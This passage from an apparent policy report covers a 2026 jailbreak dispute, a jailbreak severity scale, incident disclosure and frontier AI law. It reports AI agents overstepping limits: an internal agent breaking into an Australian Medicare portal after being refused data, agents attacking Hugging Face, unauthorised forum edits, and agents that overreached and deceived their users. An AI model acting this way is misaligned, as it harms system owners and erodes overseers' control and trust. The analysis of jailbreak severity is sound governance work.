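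The technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. When Anthropic repeated the work, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and code with planted flaws. She called the order an overreaction that would harm defenders.

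Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its general claims about Fable 5 deserve more caution. It said on the day of the order that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's own documentation for the model describes a jailbreak that AISI developed for single exchanges within hours and extended to agents within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request. The officials were still right that determined experts could get past the safeguards. Their case was weaker if, as press reports suggested, they wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, because no developer has any.

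### Who lost access

British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost the model, according to Fortune (2026). The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) complained that studios had to adapt overnight after losing tools for prototyping, translation and testing. About 100 security specialists signed a letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). Agents that stopped halfway through a task were costly to rebuild, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that sells advice on such problems.

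None of these accounts estimates the damage or describes a hospital that had to cancel treatment. The damage was probably modest, because hardly anyone can make a model essential to their work in four days. In India, for instance, firms had only begun to experiment with the model, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by the security company Indusface. Anthropic's other models also kept running, so most customers could go back to the one they had used the week before. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have been far more disruptive. Mythos 5 users may have lost more, since they were using it to find flaws in their own critical software.

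Customers outside the United States run the risk that a foreign government's order will cut off their access to a model, and no contract with the developer can remove that risk. Thorsten Holz, a German security researcher quoted by The Decoder, found it striking that one such order could shut down a model for European companies overnight.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June the two sides had no agreed way to judge the jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The sum of four scores determines the level. The table shows these scores for two invented jailbreaks.

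| What the score measures | A minor jailbreak | A serious jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, because free tools find the same flaws | Expert-level help that no other tool offers |
| Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on | A few | Most |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works first time | Works first time |
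| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Already public | Already public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor jailbreak is as easy to find and use as the serious one, but it gets the lowest level, CJS-0, because scoring stops when a jailbreak adds no capability. Amazon's technique would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The government could have tested that comparison by giving other models the same task, which would have been more useful than arguing about who was reckless.

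Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding the scores is like adding logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. A jailbreak that is both broad and easy to use is therefore much worse than one that is only broad. The total sets a minimum level, which the developer can raise, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but can't lower.

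The level also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds. But as open models improve, the same help with an attack will get a lower rating, even though the attack does as much damage as before.

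The discoverability score is the least convincing part. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if one trusted researcher needed months to find it and keeps it secret. That score is justified only if no criminal has found the jailbreak independently, which the developer usually can't know.

CNAS proposed a rival test four days before Anthropic outlined its own. It also has four parts, including one with no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale, which considers whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce and judge each jailbreak, so that the developer doesn't assess its own failures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff have long used to decide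 which software flaws to fix first. That system is useful because the whole industry shares it. Anthropic published its draft for comment in the summer, and no agreed standard seems to have followed by early December.

### Telling the people affected

An incident rating doesn't help people who never hear about the incident. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September (Nolan, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared" and acknowledged that it needed standards for disclosure. That reasoning overlooks the forum's owners, to whom similar incidents elsewhere made no difference.

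OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents later that month. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A rising count may therefore reflect a more thorough search of old records rather than worse behaviour. METR's independent list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is also limited to cases that someone has made public. It has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, including 25 that involved both overreach and deception.

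The breach of an Australian government website shows where delays occur. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

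| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff first saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach | 97 |

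More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, which the government's security staff had not noticed either. Better monitoring might have shortened that period. OpenAI could have avoided the next 29 days of delay without new technology, because it knew which agency it had to tell and could have telephoned. *Expressed my disappointment* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and how OpenAI notified the government. The government closed the portal and began an inquiry. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

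A company can have good reasons to wait a few days before announcing a flaw publicly, since attackers could exploit it before anyone has fixed it. Those reasons don't justify delaying a private warning to the owner, who has to make the repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep information for investigators and hand it over on request. The Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September.

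### A withdrawal plan for users who can't stop

Customers can prepare for losing a model, but only the developer can decide how to withdraw it. Suppose a hospital uses a model overnight to summarise patients' records for the morning shift, and the developer learns of a serious cyber jailbreak at 5 p.m. on a Friday.

The developer's plan should start with measures that don't interrupt the hospital's work. The developer could block the affected kind of request for everyone, or send those requests to a fallback model, while the summaries continue. If that isn't enough, it could limit the model to customers whose identity it has already checked. CNAS recommends a similar range of responses, from a patch to a complete shutdown. Anthropic could not limit access this way in June because it didn't know its users' nationality. With verified records, it might have kept American hospitals connected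 while complying with the order, though British hospitals would still have lost access.

If the developer has to withdraw the model, it should keep the previous version available, with enough computing capacity for everybody who will switch to it at once. The hospital should have tested that version in advance. The developer also has to check that the jailbreak doesn't work equally well on the previous version, which may have weaker safeguards.

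Agents need time to stop safely. The developer could refuse new tasks immediately but give running agents half an hour to finish a step and save a record of their work. In June, only a few hours passed between the order and the shutdown, and customers couldn't prepare because they didn't know about the order.

The hospital also needs a message that reaches somebody on duty. The developer should keep a named emergency contact for each critical customer and test it regularly, because a general inbox may go unread for a day and a half, as in Australia. It should tell the hospital which versions are affected, when access ends, what will replace the model and when to expect more news. It should also publish the conditions for the model's return, for example that outside testers have attacked the repaired classifier, so that customers can judge whether to wait or move to another supplier.

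Exempting essential users from a withdrawal is risky because a thief with a hospital's account would also keep access. If criminals are already using a jailbreak to attack power grids, the developer may have to cut off everyone immediately. A hospital that cannot stop work therefore needs staff who can summarise the most urgent records by hand that night.

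## Laws and government agreements that bear on release

A developer releasing a frontier model must now follow laws in the EU and California as well as its own framework, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has mostly asked for voluntary cooperation, through an executive order of 2 June 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed on 29 September.

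| Rule | Binding? | Who it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Providers of models with systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | No, but signing is one way to show compliance with the Act | Companies that sign | 2025 | None of its own |
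| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large developers, much as in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Only on federal agencies | Models with advanced cyber abilities | 2 June 2026 | None |
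| White House Accord | No | Six companies | 29 September 2026 | None |

Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment to the Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

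For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum penalty would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or about 26 minutes' revenue.

### Assessing the risks beforehand

Under Article 55, a provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including test attacks, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and tampering. The article does not specify how much testing is enough.

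Much of the detail is in the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It must set an acceptable level for each risk in advance, and it may go ahead only if the model stays within those levels. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

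California's SB 53 gives companies more discretion. It requires large developers to write and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but sets no minimum standard for that framework, so a company with vague rules could comply more easily than one with strict rules. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident involving certain dangerous abilities or behaviour could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

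SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. This is useful because the models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI.

### What the public gets to read

When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must also publish its framework and explain any significant change to it within 30 days.

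A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The argument over whether OpenAI should have halted work on Astra could therefore become a legal one, though a court might hold the company only to the separate document it keeps for its legal obligations.

In the EU, companies that sign the Code send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, normally by the time of release. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full report can include details of an attack that would be dangerous to publish, but outside researchers can't check whether the AI Office read it well.

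### Who may test the model

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. The Code commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside testing they arranged, but it doesn't require them to arrange any.

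The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

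Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works because its terms are secret. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests have supplied much of the public evidence about safeguards.

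The Accord addresses checks inside the company as well as outside it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The two-page text calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
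2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The third and fourth layers would fill gaps in the companies' own frameworks. The text also includes a request that companies make sure their models don't break into other people's systems. But a company could ignore all of this without breaking the law. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

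### What developers must report afterwards

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm, and the two US states have set their own.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
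| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so they don't make the developer look for incidents. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it told the Australian government. A five-day limit would have removed most of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. The rules require reports to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, but they don't require a developer to warn the owner of a damaged system such as the Australian health portal.

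SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company and copied some files might meet neither condition. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, which gives the state another way to hear about problems a company would rather not disclose.

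### Who can stop a release

Of these rules, only the EU AI Act explicitly lets a regulator take a model off the market. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. For example, it could order Moonshot to stop offering Kimi in the EU, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

Neither state law requires permission for a release. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not include this ban. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval.

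That disclaimer covers only powers under that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing will remember this, which helps explain why Conner's title calls the voluntary framework a "de facto" licensing system. Under an open licensing law, developers would at least know what standard they had to meet and be able to appeal.

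### Enforcement so far

Both main US enforcement actions rely on older consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month under its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

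California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 cases to the public.

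Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta further alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, but if the figure of 80 is right, anyone who judged OpenAI's record from its public list saw about a third of the cases.

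The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about interference with rights that a community shares. Civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by counting misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders the state seeks may matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

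### Proposals for new law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go well beyond SB 53. In the November essay on pacing the frontier, he outlines a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop successively better AI systems, with people playing less and less part. Amodei thinks a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

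The first three elements build on what some companies already do, so a law could mostly extend those practices to everyone else. The last two would be new and much harder to write. A speed limit needs a measure of speed, and training compute would be a poor one. A limit on all companies would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect, and Anthropic is among the leaders.

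OpenAI has argued for fewer overlapping rules. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Companies would then not have to write the same report several times, but California would be relying on bodies it doesn't control.

Some federal policymakers want to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order sought to limit state regulation of AI, though an order can't repeal a state law by itself. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. If Congress suspended SB 53 before the federal rules were ready, the US would have no binding law written specifically for frontier releases.

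### Objections to these rules

A common objection is that regulation protects large firms from competition. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue but 0.025% at one with $20 billion. California's revenue threshold spares smaller companies most of the burden, and few of them could afford to train a frontier model anyway. The objection is stronger against embedded evaluators and permanent audits, because their costs would probably grow more slowly than a company's size.

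Others worry about delays for defenders. Under the executive order, the government has its 30 days with the model before trusted partners get it, so a hospital's security team might wait a month longer. Open models have recently matched the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months, so a 30-day delay could use up a seventh to a quarter of the defenders' head start. Defenders would lose much less of that time if the government tested the model while the developer was still finishing its safeguards.

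A third criticism is that most of these rules rely on evidence that the companies write themselves. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report and the alleged gap between 27 and 80 incidents both support this criticism. Penalties for misleading statements help only if someone can detect them, so the Commission's right to test models is probably more useful than another required report.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object to the focus on developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. A well-defended hospital is harder to attack whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model, though resilience probably helps less against a biological weapon.

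The executive order includes some resilience measures. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing fixes. These measures protect organisations against attack but don't prepare them to lose a model they depend on.

### Dependence on one model

EU law comes closest to covering that problem. An explanatory paragraph of the AI Act lists disruption of critical sectors among possible systemic risks. The Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, and the Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The cheap model in the earlier example, which served a thousand clinics and a hundred banks, would fall far short of that number.

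Even for a designated model, a company would not need a plan for an outage. The four risks the Code always requires companies to consider all concern dangerous abilities or behaviour. The Code's two-day reporting deadline applies to "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, so a ten-hour failure that stopped work at hundreds of clinics would probably not qualify unless it seriously harmed somebody. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover ordinary outages either.

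Sector rules on critical suppliers, such as the EU's DORA, deal with dependence more directly, but DORA covers only finance and applies to a supplier in this way only once regulators have designated it. A developer could therefore comply with every rule in the first table and still stop offering a model to clinics that rely on it without notifying them first, unless their contracts require notice.
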